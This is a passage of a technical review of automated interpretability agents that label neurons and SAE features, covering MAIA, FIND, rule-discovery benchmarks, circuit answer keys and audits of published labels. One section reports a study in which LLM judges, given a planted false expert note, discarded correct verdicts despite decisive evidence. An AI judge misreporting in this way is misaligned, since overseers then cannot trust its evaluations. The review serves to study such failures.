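| ResNet-152, res.3 (middle) | 25 | 1.28 | 0.70 | 2.59 | 0.58 |
| ResNet-152, res.4 (late) | 30 | 7.10 | 1.74 | 7.89 | 1.99 |

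In the early CLIP layer, MAIA's labels barely predicted which pictures would activate the units. The experts' labels did no better, and pictures that fitted them activated the units *less* than neutral ones did. The experts' figures are rough because they can have labelled only two or three of the ten units in the layer. Still, the problem is unlikely to be peculiar to MAIA, since people with the same tools also failed. Early layers of image models tend to respond to edges and textures, which are hard to name and appear in almost any picture. Words could capture something about these units, though, because pictures that fitted the labels from CLIP-Dissect, another method that runs no experiments, activated them more than neutral ones did (2.34 against 1.82).

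The results for ResNet's res.3 layer are more suggestive. The experts' labels produced a gap of 2.01 and MAIA's a gap of 0.58, although both had access to the same experiments. MAIA could have scored lower because it stopped too early or because it was worse at spotting what the pictures had in common. The experts also labelled only about six of the 25 units, and those may have been easier than the rest. They ran a median of seven experiments per unit and as many as 39 on the hardest. Comparing these counts with MAIA's would show whether MAIA also ran more experiments on hard units or stopped after about the same number each time.

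In a further test, crowd workers read a label and tried to pick out the one group of ImageNet photographs, among four groups, that strongly activated the unit. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Each model contributed 25 units:

| Source of the label | ResNet-152 | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 66% | 57% | 48% |
| MAIA | 79% | 65% | 67% |
| Experts | 85% | 70% | 81% |

The experts' labels did better than MAIA's in every model, by 14 points in DINO. MAIA's labels were good, but whether they often matched the experts' depends on the test. Neither test penalized overly narrow labels much. In this one, the correct photographs were by definition ones that strongly activated the unit, so a label that covered only the unit's strongest meaning could score very well.

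### Whether the experiments changed anything

MAIA's labels became less accurate on average when Rott Shaham and colleagues removed its ability to generate images and left it with only the top examples. MAIA therefore wasn't using its experiments only to approve a first guess, since that would not have made its labels more accurate. The labels also became less accurate when MAIA could generate images but not see the top examples. Top examples can lead an agent to too narrow a guess, but across ordinary units they seem to have helped MAIA more than they misled it. Because these results are averages, the opposite could still be true for a group of polysemantic units.

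A second application provides better evidence that experiments can correct what top images suggest. The researchers trained a small classifier on pictures of four dog breeds, each of which tended to appear against its own kind of background. A unit's top images might then show one breed on one background, making it impossible to tell from them which the unit responded to. MAIA could test the two separately. It examined 50 units and kept 22 that it judged to respond to a breed regardless of background. A new classifier that used only those units was right 83.7% of the time on pictures with the pairings changed, compared with 73.1% for the original. When GPT-4V only described the top images and the researchers kept the 23 units with dog-related descriptions, accuracy was 69.0%. The comparison is imperfect because MAIA selected units itself, while people made the other selection from captions.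 Still, the same underlying model led to a much better selection when it could run tests.

MAIA also scored higher on two of three models when DALL-E 3 replaced Stable Diffusion as its image generator. The average activation on predicted-positive pictures rose from 3.56 to 4.64 in ResNet-152 and from 3.62 to 4.34 in CLIP, but fell slightly in DINO, from 1.98 to 1.88. Rott Shaham and colleagues concluded that MAIA was limited by the quality of its tools, not by its ability to use them. This seems too strong, because DALL-E 3 also made the test pictures, and some of the gain may come from MAIA having experimented on pictures of the same kind. The underwater case also gives no evidence of a faulty tool, since MAIA could have generated more pictures and didn't.

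### Synthetic units with two meanings

Nobody has a complete list of a real unit's correct meanings to check a label against, so Rott Shaham and colleagues also built 85 synthetic units. Each one uses software that looks for a chosen concept in a picture and returns its confidence as the activation. Some units respond to a single concept, such as stripes. Others respond to a concept only when a second one is present, such as a dog with a leash. About two dozen are built to be polysemantic, responding to either of two concepts, such as "firework or whisker", "stairs or fruit" and "shoe or boat".

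The published results do not separate these two-concept units from the rest, so they do not show directly how often MAIA finds one meaning and misses the other. Crowd workers saw the true label of a synthetic unit beside two descriptions and chose the description that matched better. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of trials, MAIA's to the experts' in 53%, and the experts' to MILAN's in 83%.

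The 0.73 doesn't indicate how well MAIA did on the two-concept units. MAIA could have lost every comparison on those units, won all the others, and still scored about 0.73. A label can also win a comparison without being complete. For the "firework or whisker" unit, judges would probably prefer "fireworks" to "bright objects at night", even though "fireworks" omits half of what the unit responds to.

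Even a separate figure for polysemantic units would cover only a fairly easy kind. A synthetic unit's activation depends on how confidently the software detects a concept, and the design doesn't make either of the two meanings weaker than the other. The top 15 examples, which came from a different collection of captioned images, may therefore often include both. MAIA would then see evidence of the second meaning before it chose a label. If a real unit activated at 10 on one concept and at 5 on another, the top examples would show only the first.

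### Meanings that no label mentions

The test on real units can miss something that all three labels leave out. Rott Shaham and colleagues pooled the prompts from all three labels to catch incomplete ones. Their example is a unit that responds to trains or dogs. If MAIA's label is "trains" and another label includes dogs, the pool contains prompts about dogs, and GPT-4 may choose some of them as neutral pictures for MAIA's label. Those pictures then activate the unit, which lowers MAIA's score. But if all three labels are "trains", a picture of a dog enters the test only by accident. The researchers partly concede this gap, acknowledging that the test mainly distinguishes between labelling methods and depends on those methods to produce relevant prompts.

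The three labels are also likely to omit the same meanings. MILAN describes only the top images, MAIA usually starts from them, and the experts had MAIA's tools and instructions. All three are therefore most likely to miss meanings that don't appear in the top 15 images, and none is penalized for missing them.

The penalty can be mild even when another label names the second meaning. Suppose the unit activates at 10 on trains and dogs and at zero on everything else, MAIA and the experts write "trains", and MILAN writes "dogs". The pool then has 14 prompts about trains, 7 about dogs and 21 about neither. GPT-4 has to choose MAIA's seven neutral prompts from the 28 that don't involve trains. If it chooses at random, it picks 1.75 dog prompts on average, and the unit's activation on the neutral pictures averages 2.5. Compared with 10 on the train pictures, that looks like the result of a good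 label with a little noise.

### Later agents

Researchers have kept building on MAIA, but it isn't clear that any of them has measured how often such an agent keeps or adopts a wrong early label. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) introduced SAIA, which looks for the visual attributes that an image model depends on. SAIA runs on newer models, mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its programs can reuse variables from earlier experiments, so results remain available even if the agent chose not to log them. SAIA keeps the tools that describe and summarise images, and it can still start from the top examples.

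The later LessWrong post *Automating interpretability with agents* describes an agent that labels SAE features in Gemma 2, a language model from Google. The agent could test hypotheses and steer the model, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's internal state to see how its output changes. Its labels matched the scores of those from Delphi, a labelling library by the research group EleutherAI that does not use an agent. Human experts with the full set of tools on Neuronpedia scored lower than both. Either the agent's experiments did little to improve its labels or the scoring missed the improvement, and the experts' low scores are some reason to doubt the scoring.

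*AnyBottle* (2026) still uses a MAIA agent to label visual concepts, with shorter instructions for models that can handle less text. The software prompts the agent to conclude after 25 rounds. This limit is at least even-handed, since it applies whether or not the latest result favours the label, but the agent may stop earlier, whenever it is "confident". The instructions also recommend small experiments of one to three prompts or edits at a time. The functions they list include top examples, image generation and image editing, but not the separate image describer that Rott Shaham and colleagues had added to counter confirmation bias.

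## Experiments with known answers or planted beliefs

Researchers can trace an agent's mistakes more easily when they know the right answer in advance. In some experiments, they therefore give agents functions with known rules to work out. In others, they plant a false belief in an agent and compare its conclusions with those it reaches without the belief.

### Functions with a known rule

Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, wrote more than 2,000 small functions that a language model could run on any input but whose code it could not read. The models they tested are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The functions came in four types:

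| Type | Simple example | Harder variant |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | multiply by *a* and add *b* | outputs in one interval break the rule |
| Text strings | "apple" becomes "APPLE" | two operations in a row |
| Concepts | high scores for words about plants | high scores for words about either of two subjects |
| Facts | a country gives its capital | a country gives its capital, except in Asia |

The concept functions most resemble units, and they work much like MAIA's later synthetic units. Each takes a word and returns a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the word relates to a subject. Of these functions, 140 have one subject and 60 have two.

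To grade a description, the researchers gave it to another language model along with three candidate examples, only one of which came from the function. The grader had to pick that one, so guessing would be right a third of the time. It answered ten such questions per function. For functions on numbers and strings, the agent also had to write code that reproduced the outputs.

GPT-4 did best of the four models but still failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Its code was good enough for 33% of the number functions and 23% of the string functions. On concepts and facts, Schwettmann and colleagues compared an agent that ran experiments, a one-pass version that received ten ready-made examples (two related to the function and eight unrelated), and an agent that received the examples and then ran experiments:

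| GPT-4's success rate | Experiments only | Examples only | Examples, then experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 56% | 89% | 89% |
| Facts | 78% | 74% | 92% |

The agent without examples tended to start with everyday words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids. Once GPT-4 had examples, running its own experiments did not improve its score on concepts but raised its score on facts by 18 points. Experiments seem to help most when the examples are incomplete.

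Agents often described the general rule and missed a local exception. An agent can easily do this without favoring the general rule. In some number functions the exception covers an interval only 5 to 20 units long, and the agent could test inputs from −128 to 128. A random test lands in a 10-unit interval about 4% of the time, so 20 random tests all miss it about 45% of the time. Testing every 10 units would always find it. The agent's instructions included a warning that such an interval might exist, so it had a reason to search more systematically.

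The scoring also gave little weight to exceptions. For a fact function with an exception, only two of the ten questions tested the exception, so a description that left it out could still get the other eight right. The 92% for facts therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4 found 92% of the exceptions.

Two published transcripts show GPT-4 writing descriptions that its own test results contradict. In one, the function's output falls from 9.7 to 0.7 as the input rises from about 3 to about 9. GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50 and got 8.05 for an input of 5 and 3.81 for an input of 6. It then wrote that the output falls between −6 and 0 and is 0.7 for inputs above 0. This looks like a mistake in reading a long list of numbers. GPT-4's only earlier hypothesis, that the output changed somewhere between −50 and 50, was correct.

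The other transcript is closer to confirmation bias. The function responded to road transport, and GPT-4 received 0.98 for "car" and "bus" but only 0.13 for "train". It still proposed ground transportation, which includes trains. It then tested "motorcycle", "scooter", "helicopter", "submarine" and "spaceship" and kept its label, although each of these words fits both categories or neither. "Tram" or "locomotive" would have been a better test. But "train" scored far above "boat" (0.0004), so GPT-4 could reasonably have taken the 0.13 as weak support for its label. The error is small, and one transcript cannot show how common such errors are.

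### Rule-discovery games

FIND scores the final description, not the choice of tests. Recent versions of Wason's 2-4-6 task record both.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers with words. A model might receive "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", which are all vertebrates, when the hidden rule is "animals". On each turn, it states its current hypothesis, proposes three more items and learns whether they fit the rule. It can also announce a rule, and if the rule is wrong, it continues, up to a limit of 20 turns. Because the starting items come from a small part of the hidden category, the model's first guess is usually too narrow. A label based only on top examples also tends to be too narrow.

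The best of the 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the rule in 75 of 100 games, and 27% of its tests were positive. The models that do not write out long reasoning before answering each found the rule in at most 41% of games, and between 66% and 82% of their tests were positive. Across all 12 models, those that ran more positive tests tended to find fewer rules (a rank correlation of −0.78). The share of tests that refuted the model's current guess ranged from 18% for Llama 4 Maverick to 59% for GPT-OSS-20B.

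The share of positive tests, which Bertolazzi and colleagues call "confirmation bias", is more accurately a measure of test choice. As Klayman and Ha argued, positive tests are often sensible, but they were a poor choice here because the games made most guesses too narrow. To check this, the researchers had GPT-5-Mini compare the current guess with the hidden rule on every turn. For almost every model, the guess was too narrow on more than half of the turns.

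In *Failing to Falsify*, which kept the number version, the link between positive tests and failure is less simple. Models with a higher ratio of conflicting to fitting tests again found more rules. But three sizes of the Qwen3 model could run with or without long reasoning, and the comparison between the two goes the other way:

| Model | Rules found, without → with reasoning | Conflicting tests per fitting test, without → with reasoning |
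|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% → 21% | 0.35 → 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% → 34% | 0.72 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% → 41% | 0.50 → 0.14 |

With reasoning switched on, all three models chose more one-sided tests and still found more rules. One possible reason is that positive tests could expose more errors in this game. Each starting set fitted four rules, including "all odd" and "the middle number is the largest", any of which could be the hidden one. If a model guesses "all odd" when the hidden rule is "the middle number is the largest", it can refute its guess with a positive test such as 9, 5, 1, which fits the guess but not the rule. Reasoning may also have helped the models make better guesses or interpret the answers better.

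The quality of the guesses mattered in the word game too. In the games it lost, GPT-5.2-Chat spent a larger share of its turns on guesses that only partly overlapped with the rule. In 92% of those games, it tried at least one guess about spelling, such as a shared first letter. Trying one bad hypothesis after another is a different problem from holding on to a single one.

Agents can also find the right evidence and fail to use it. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, agents had to diagnose a known fault in each of 43 organisms. Of the experiments they chose before committing to a diagnosis, 24.1% could distinguish the true fault from a rival, compared with 19.2% for random choices. The researchers identified those experiments using information the agents didn't have, so the agents could not be expected to choose them every time. But the agents came across distinguishing evidence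 in nearly every session and ran a median of 16 more experiments after first seeing it. They often reached the wrong diagnosis anyway, which neither missing evidence nor stopping early can explain.

These results show that language models often choose tests that cannot expose an overly narrow guess. The same models may well do this when they label units. Tests outside the guess are also less likely to help there, because a unit's second meaning may cover very few inputs. In the word game, the hidden category is large, so someone who guesses "vertebrates" can find the error by trying three insects.

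### Published circuits as an answer key

The closest thing to a known answer for parts of a real network is a description published by human experts. Haklay and colleagues collected six such descriptions, each from a study of a circuit, a set of components that together perform one task. In the indirect object task, for example, a model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The published circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small has 18 attention heads, which the original researchers sorted into six groups by function.

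Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, and had it describe the components of each circuit one at a time. It began with some results from ten example prompts and then worked in rounds:

1. It analysed the results of the previous round.
2. It wrote down three to five hypotheses that could explain them.
3. It chose the next experiments and gave a reason for each.

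The agent could see which tokens a head attended to and which next words the model's internal state favoured partway through its layers. It could replace a component's output with the output from a different prompt to see how the model's answer changed. It could write its own prompts for all these experiments, and it decided when to finish. It made 6,382 tool calls in total, an average of 14.2 over 4.5 rounds for each component.

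A one-pass version, also built on Claude Opus 4.1, received a fixed set of results from the same tools and wrote its descriptions straight away. GPT-5 then matched every description to one of the published descriptions for that circuit. The agent did no better overall than the one-pass version. Both came fairly close to the human answers, but neither matched them consistently.

This coarse test may have hidden a real difference. One circuit had only two published groups, so a random match would be right half the time, and no circuit had more than seven. The scoring also gave no credit for a better investigation. The agent did run tests that could have refuted its ideas. In one, it replaced the two people in the indirect object task with a company and a client to see whether a head depended on grammatical roles or on the meaning of giving.

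A second comparison, which did not use the human answers, also showed no clear advantage for the agent. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. Haklay and colleagues used this to test whether each system had grouped similar heads together. On average, the agent's groups were better than the one-pass version's in two of five tasks and worse in three. This test evaluates only the groups, so a system could score well even if its descriptions were wrong.

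Requiring the agent to list several hypotheses should make it less likely to commit to one early. Haklay and colleagues did not run the agent without this requirement, so the requirement's effect is unknown.

Claude Opus 4.1 may also have memorised some answers before it ran any experiments. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the indirect object circuit without giving it any results, it listed individual heads and their functions. Its analysis never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its descriptions did not use the published terminology. However, the one-pass version described one head as a "name mover", the original researchers' term. GPT-5, which did the matching, also showed signs of having memorised the circuit.

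A remembered answer can act as an early label that never appears in the transcript. The agent scores well if that answer is correct, even if it ignored its experiments, and if the answer is wrong, the agent may still favour it for reasons that readers of the transcript can't see. However, neither system scored perfectly, even on the circuit that Claude could recite from memory.

Haklay and colleagues tested how much the two systems relied on their evidence by mixing noise into it. They shuffled the numbers in each experimental result and gave the systems a blend of the real and shuffled versions:

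(1 − *α*) × real result + *α* × shuffled result

The systems received the real results when *α* was 0 and only noise when it was 1. The researchers also tried five values between 0.5 and 0.9. Accuracy on the indirect object circuit fell clearly only when *α* passed 0.7. Memory alone cannot account for the systems' performance, because a system that only recited the answer would have done equally well with pure noise.

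Noise up to 0.7 may have had little effect because Claude filled the gaps from memory, or because it found the real pattern despite the noise. Haklay and colleagues accept that either explanation could be right. The second is plausible even at *α* = 0.7. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the repeated name in every prompt. With that much noise, the repeated name still receives about 28% each time, while a larger false peak of about 63% falls on a different token from prompt to prompt. A describer that compares ten prompts could notice that only the smaller peak consistently falls on the same kind of token.

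Repeating the test on a circuit that Claude cannot recite could separate these explanations. If accuracy again held up until 0.7, memory would not be needed to explain it. The test would still not measure confirmation bias, because noise weakens the evidence for the right answer without supporting another one. A better test would give the agent a different head's results under the remembered head's name, so that its memory and its evidence pointed to different labels.

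Some of the published descriptions may be wrong or incomplete. The "previous-token" head that attended most to the previous token in only 42% of 150 texts came from this set of circuits. In another circuit, both systems found several heads that did not consistently behave as the original paper had described. In such cases, the scoring marks an agent wrong for reporting what it found and gives it full credit for repeating the published label. Agreement with human experts is therefore weak evidence that an agent has avoided confirmation bias.

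### A false note from an expert

Brown and colleagues planted an early belief by giving false notes to language models that judge other agents' work. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files. Each judge first evaluated a piece of work three times without a note, and the researchers took its majority verdict. They then added one sentence in which a "domain expert" confidently asserted the opposite, and had the judge evaluate the same work three more times. Automatic checks supplied the correct verdict. Because only the note had changed, a difference between the two majority verdicts can be attributed largely to the note.

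All four judges abandoned some correct verdicts on each of the five sets of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned an average of 18%, well below the worst case of 40%. Judges abandoned about one correct verdict in ten even when the only challenge was a hesitant note from someone who claimed only to have skimmed the work.

For the two Claude judges, 67% to 75% of the overturned verdicts were cases of over-trust, in which the judge reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. One judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly and still marked the work as failed. The failures of the two open-weight judges were spread more evenly across over-trust, invented evidence or requirements, and stopping early. Three language models classified the failures, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was also a judge, so the exact shares are less certain than the overturned verdicts.

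The Claude judges changed correct verdicts slightly more often when they took more turns to investigate. The extra investigation may not have been the cause, because harder cases may both take longer and leave more room for doubt. The open-weight judges changed correct verdicts less often when they took more turns.

Trust in the note's source seems to have been a large part of the effect. Brown and colleagues varied the note in a related task, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to list the types of error in a failed piece of work. A note that asserted an error had far more effect than one that asked the judge to check for it, although both raised the same hypothesis. Confident notes had more effect than tentative ones, and notes from a domain expert had more effect than notes from another language model. If having a hypothesis in mind were enough to bias the judge, these differences should have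 been smaller.

Some deference to an expert is also reasonable. In cases that Sonnet 4.6 had judged wrongly without a note, it changed its verdict 30% of the time when given a note with the correct one. The clearest failures are cases where the judge found decisive evidence and then disregarded it.

This is indirect evidence about labelling, because an agent that makes its own first guess has no expert to defer to. The judges also chose between two verdicts on tasks with checkable results, whereas a labelling agent chooses among countless possible descriptions, and its evidence is rarely as decisive as 200 correctly moved rows. The experiment is most relevant to an agent that has to check an existing label, though the effect may be weaker if the agent knows that the label came from another language model.

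FIND's functions would allow a more direct experiment. Researchers could give two copies of an agent the same false label for a function, telling the first that an expert wrote the label and the second that it had proposed the label itself earlier. A third copy would start without a label. If the second copy kept the false label, trust in an expert could not be the reason.

### Two prompts for the same features

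A comparison on chest radiographs is closer to real labelling. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop an image model from using a shortcut to detect pneumothorax (collapsed lung). Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, so a model can learn to look for the drain instead of the disease. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the image model and kept the 120 features that best separated patients with pneumothorax from those without.

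Claude Opus 5.5 labelled every feature twice, with a different prompt each time. Both times it received the five radiographs that activated the feature most strongly, with the activation marked on each image. In one prompt, Claude was told that every pneumothorax case in the training data had a chest drain, and was asked how specifically the feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. In the other, which did not mention drains, it was asked how far the feature marked something that was not itself evidence of pneumothorax, such as medical equipment or writing on the image. Claude answered a single request per feature in each set-up and ran no tests, although Fel and colleagues call the two set-ups agents.

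The researchers kept 24 features from the drain prompt and 38 from the general one, and 18 features appeared in both sets. Expectation does not explain the whole difference, because the prompts also set different tasks. Many of the 20 features found only with the general prompt probably belong in its set. They include features for heart-monitor leads, text and image borders, which were outside the drain prompt's task.

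The six features that only the drain prompt picked out are more interesting, because a drain counts as medical equipment and a feature that clearly marks one should have scored highly under both prompts. Perhaps the mention of drains led Claude to see tubes in ambiguous images, much as people's expectations changed how they rated a child in the videotape experiment. Or it may have helped Claude recognise real tubes it otherwise overlooked. Some of the six may also have fallen just short of the general prompt's cut-off, a score of 8 out of 10. Fel and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary when Claude answers the same prompt twice, so chance could account for some of the disagreement.

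To isolate the effect of expectation, the two prompts would have to be identical except for the sentence about drains. Running each prompt several times would show how much the answers vary by chance, and radiologists could check the features for which the two prompts produced different answers.

Fel and colleagues used each set of features to find images that probably contained drains or other shortcuts, and then trained the classifier to rely less on those shortcuts. The two sets worked about equally well despite their differences. This use needed only enough correct features to identify the shortcut, so a few wrong labels would have done little harm.

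## Audits of published labels against new inputs and interventions

An audit tests a finished label on inputs that the describing model may never have received. It doesn't need a published correct answer, because the unit's activations on the new inputs show whether the label fits. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) is an early systematic audit of the labels that OpenAI released for GPT-2 XL that year. It covered only labels with high simulation scores, and even these were poor descriptions of when the neurons activate.

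### Testing a label on new sentences

Huang and colleagues treated each label as a set of strings. For example, "years between 2000 and 2003" stands for "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003". They counted a label as correct if the neuron's activation was above zero on every string in its set and on no others.

To look for strings that fit but don't activate the neuron, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and write a sentence around each. To look for strings that activate the neuron but don't fit, they searched a large body of text for whatever activated it and asked GPT-3.5 which of those strings the label covered. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and removed the wrong or ambiguous ones. They then calculated three figures for each label:

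- *precision* = strings that fit the label and activate the neuron / all tested strings that fit the label
- *recall* = strings that fit the label and activate the neuron / all tested strings that activate the neuron
- *F1* = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The audit covered 300 labels, drawn at random from about 1,700 with simulation scores of at least 0.8. (OpenAI's announcement had put the number of such labels at just over 1,000.) On average, 64% of the strings that fitted a label activated its neuron (precision), and 50% of the tested strings that activated a neuron fitted its label (recall). The average F1 was 0.56, compared with 0.00 for labels paired with random neurons. Labels about the form of words, such as their spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

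The recall figure is harder to interpret than the other because it depends on the mix of strings in the test. Suppose that 13 of the 20 strings that fit a label activate the neuron, and the researchers add 13 activating strings that don't fit it. Recall is then 0.50. If they had added 26, recall would be 0.33 for the same neuron and label. The 0.50 therefore doesn't estimate how much of the neuron's activity in ordinary text the label covers.

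With a threshold of zero, a neuron that reaches 9 on one kind of word and 0.2 on another counts as activating on both. OpenAI's method aimed to describe a neuron's strongest activations, so counting weak ones may make recall look worse than a higher threshold would. It can't explain the low precision, because a low threshold makes it easier for a string that fits the label to count as activating the neuron.

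Some errors may also come from vague wording. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to". A label like "mentions of pizza and related food items" may or may not include pasta. Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences, but the results still depend partly on how GPT-3.5 interpreted each label.

### Two labels that failed

GPT-4 labelled one neuron "days of the week". The neuron activated on some weekdays, but not in a sentence that began "Thursday is usually reserved for grocery". It also consistently activated on the names of internet platforms, such as "Google" and "Facebook", when they followed "on". The weekdays that did not activate it had no "on" before them.

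A better label might therefore be "names after the word 'on'", which would cover both "on Wednesday" and "on Facebook". If the neuron's top excerpts all contained phrases like "on Monday", GPT-4 could not have told the two labels apart. But the better label isn't complete either. Huang and colleagues list "every Wednesday evening" among the neuron's correct activations and a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence among its unexpected ones, and neither fits the pattern with "on".

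The neuron label "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" was too narrow, in Klayman and Ha's terms. Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed mainly in one word, such as "a negligible impact on the economy" and "a drastic impact on the economy". The neuron activated about as strongly on the words for large changes as on the words for small ones, so testing the label on one sentence about a large change would have exposed the error.

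Testing whether neurons also activate on the opposites of their labels would be easy, but it would catch only a small share of these errors. Huang and colleagues inspected 100 labels whose neurons activated on strings the label didn't cover, and found opposites among those strings in at least six cases. In most cases the extra strings were unrelated to the label but shared a coherent theme, as would be expected from a polysemantic neuron but not from random noise.

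### Swapping activations between sentences

A neuron can activate on years without the model relying on it for anything to do with years. Huang and colleagues therefore also tested whether changing a neuron's activation changed behaviour that depends on the concept in its label. For the concept of years, the test works like this:

1. Find a task that the model always gets right, such as completing "The year after 2023 is".
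2. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
3. Run the 2023 prompt again, with the neuron's activation replaced by the recorded one.
4. Check whether the answer changes from 2024 to 2001.

If the answer changes to 2001, the model uses information about the year that is carried by the neuron. If the answer is still 2024, there is no evidence that the model uses the neuron for this task.

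Huang and colleagues applied the test to groups of neurons rather than to each of the 300 labels. They chose six common concepts, including numbers, verbs and places, which together cover about 27% of all the labels. For each concept, they set two tasks with 256 pairs of prompts each. They then swapped the activations of a growing share of neurons, chosen at random, by their labels and scores, or by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words in the test prompts.

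Editing neurons chosen by label changed the model's answers about as often as editing neurons chosen at random. The exception was numbers, where choosing by label worked better than chance but still far worse than choosing neurons by their activations.

The test could detect an effect, because swapping every neuron in the first layer had a strong one. The 20% of first-layer neurons that best tracked the relevant words accounted for 80% of that effect, so useful neurons existed and the labels mostly failed to identify them. This is partly a failure to describe inputs, because selecting neurons by accurate labels should have found many of the same ones as selecting them by activations. The comparison favours the activations, though, since the researchers measured those on the test prompts.

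A null result from intervening on one neuron is much weaker evidence about its label. Huang and colleagues found no task in which intervening on a single neuron changed the model's answer, and even the best 20% of a layer in GPT-2 XL is 1,280 neurons. A neuron might respond only to years, as labeled, and still be one of hundreds that the model uses to represent them.

### What a failed audit means

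People often call any label that fails an audit wrong, but the failure can mean quite different things:

- The label may be false of the inputs. "Days of the week" covers sentences about Thursday that don't activate the neuron. Low precision is the sign of this.
- The label may be true but incomplete. Small changes do activate the neuron labelled "small or minor changes", but so do large ones. Low recall is the sign of this.
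- The label may be true of the inputs but silent on effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that activates on text about business and financial competition. Amplifying it makes the model write about war, and the two sides fit together in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A label that mentions only competition describes the inputs correctly.

Only false and incomplete labels bear directly on whether describing models ignore activations, because some activations contradict these labels, and a describing model could have received and disregarded them. If a label's only fault is that it omits the feature's effect on the output, no activation contradicts it. Activations alone don't reveal that effect, so a describing model could weigh every activation correctly and still write "business competition".

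A label can have more than one of these faults. "Days of the week" is false for some inputs and also incomplete. A label that fails a test of its effects may also be false for the inputs, so the failure alone doesn't show that the label's only fault is omitting the effects.

### Labels written from inputs and from outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how well labels describe both the inputs that activate a unit and the unit's effects, using about 12,000 units from four models. Their input test compares a unit's average activation on five sentences that fit the label with its average on five unrelated sentences.

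They first applied this test to labels that Neuronpedia had already published for 1,080 SAE features. Only 46% passed, as did 48% of the labels that the researchers wrote themselves by the same method. A label can pass despite serious faults, so fewer than 46% may be accurate. But a failure doesn't prove that a label is false, because a second model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote the sentences from the label alone and may have missed the exact words that activate the feature. This is more likely when the label is vague, as with the feature labeled "Mentions of notable locations, organizations, or events, particularly in various contexts".

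For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 86% of labels written from top examples passed the input test. This isn't comparable with the much lower percentage for SAE features, because a meaningless label is more likely to pass for a neuron. Most SAE features are at zero on most text, so a meaningless label would usually produce two averages of zero and fail. A neuron nearly always has some activation, so one average will exceed the other by chance, and a meaningless label would pass about half the time.

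The output test uses steering:

1. Amplify or suppress the feature while the model continues three openings, such as "I think", at four strengths. This produces 12 short texts.
2. Do the same for two other features chosen at random.
3. Give GPT-4o mini the label and the three sets of texts, and ask which set came from the labelled feature.

Guessing would be right a third of the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested labels written from top examples against labels from two methods that look only at outputs. *VocabProj* multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens, and lists the tokens that the feature raises or lowers most. *TokenChange* amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. GPT-4o mini then writes a label from the list. The researchers also gave it the evidence from all three methods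 together. The table shows the share of labels that passed the input test and the output test for three groups of SAE features:

| Evidence for the label | Llama 3.1 8B, MLP layers (input / output) | GPT-2 Small, residual stream (input / output) | GPT-2 Small, MLP layers (input / output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 56% / 50% | 44% / 44% | 40% / 34% |
| VocabProj | 20% / 48% | 24% / 43% | 6% / 38% |
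| TokenChange | 25% / 53% | 25% / 43% | 6% / 37% |
| All three | 63% / 52% | 60% / 47% | 50% / 37% |

(The residual stream is the running internal state that a model passes from layer to layer, and MLP layers are the parts that contain its neurons.)

Across all their experiments, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that labels from top examples generally did better on inputs, while labels from the other two methods generally did better on outputs. Six graduate students rated labels for 100 features in Gemma 2 and broadly agreed, though VocabProj's advantage on outputs was smaller than expected. In these three groups, the advantage on outputs is small or absent. Each figure is uncertain by about two or three percentage points, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the output test is noisy. For the MLP features of GPT-2 Small, labels from top examples did no better than guessing.

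More surprisingly, adding evidence about outputs raised the share of labels that passed the *input* test in all three groups, by 16 points in one of them. The top examples may have left out something about what activates the features, which the lists of tokens then supplied. The labels may also have been longer, which would give the model that writes the test sentences more chances to include a word that activates the feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this effect of length for a different comparison, in which labels written from the combined evidence generally did better on the input test than the three separate labels joined together. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right for the gain over top examples.

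They also manually compared labels from top examples (input labels) with labels from VocabProj (output labels) for 100 Gemma 2 features whose labels had passed both tests. The two were similar for 41% of features. For 23%, they described different aspects of the feature that made sense together, and for another 23%, the output label was a broader version of the input label. For the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear relation. One feature's input label was "References to political events and milestones", while its output label was about days, weeks and months. That input label may just not cover the feature's effects. Where the output label was broader, the input label could have been too narrow, or the feature could respond to something more specific than it promotes.

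A description can also be wrong because the original texts lacked the right inputs. Neuronpedia classes some features as "dead", meaning that nothing in its sample of text activated them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features from Gemma 2 and wrote new prompts based on how the features affect the output. They activated 62% of those in the residual stream and 9% of those in MLP layers. In most successful cases, the prompt was a single token after the marker that opens a text, which is unlike ordinary writing. Still, the "dead" label depended on the sample as well as the feature, much as the "previous-token" label may hold only for the texts used to study that attention head.

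### Steering at several strengths

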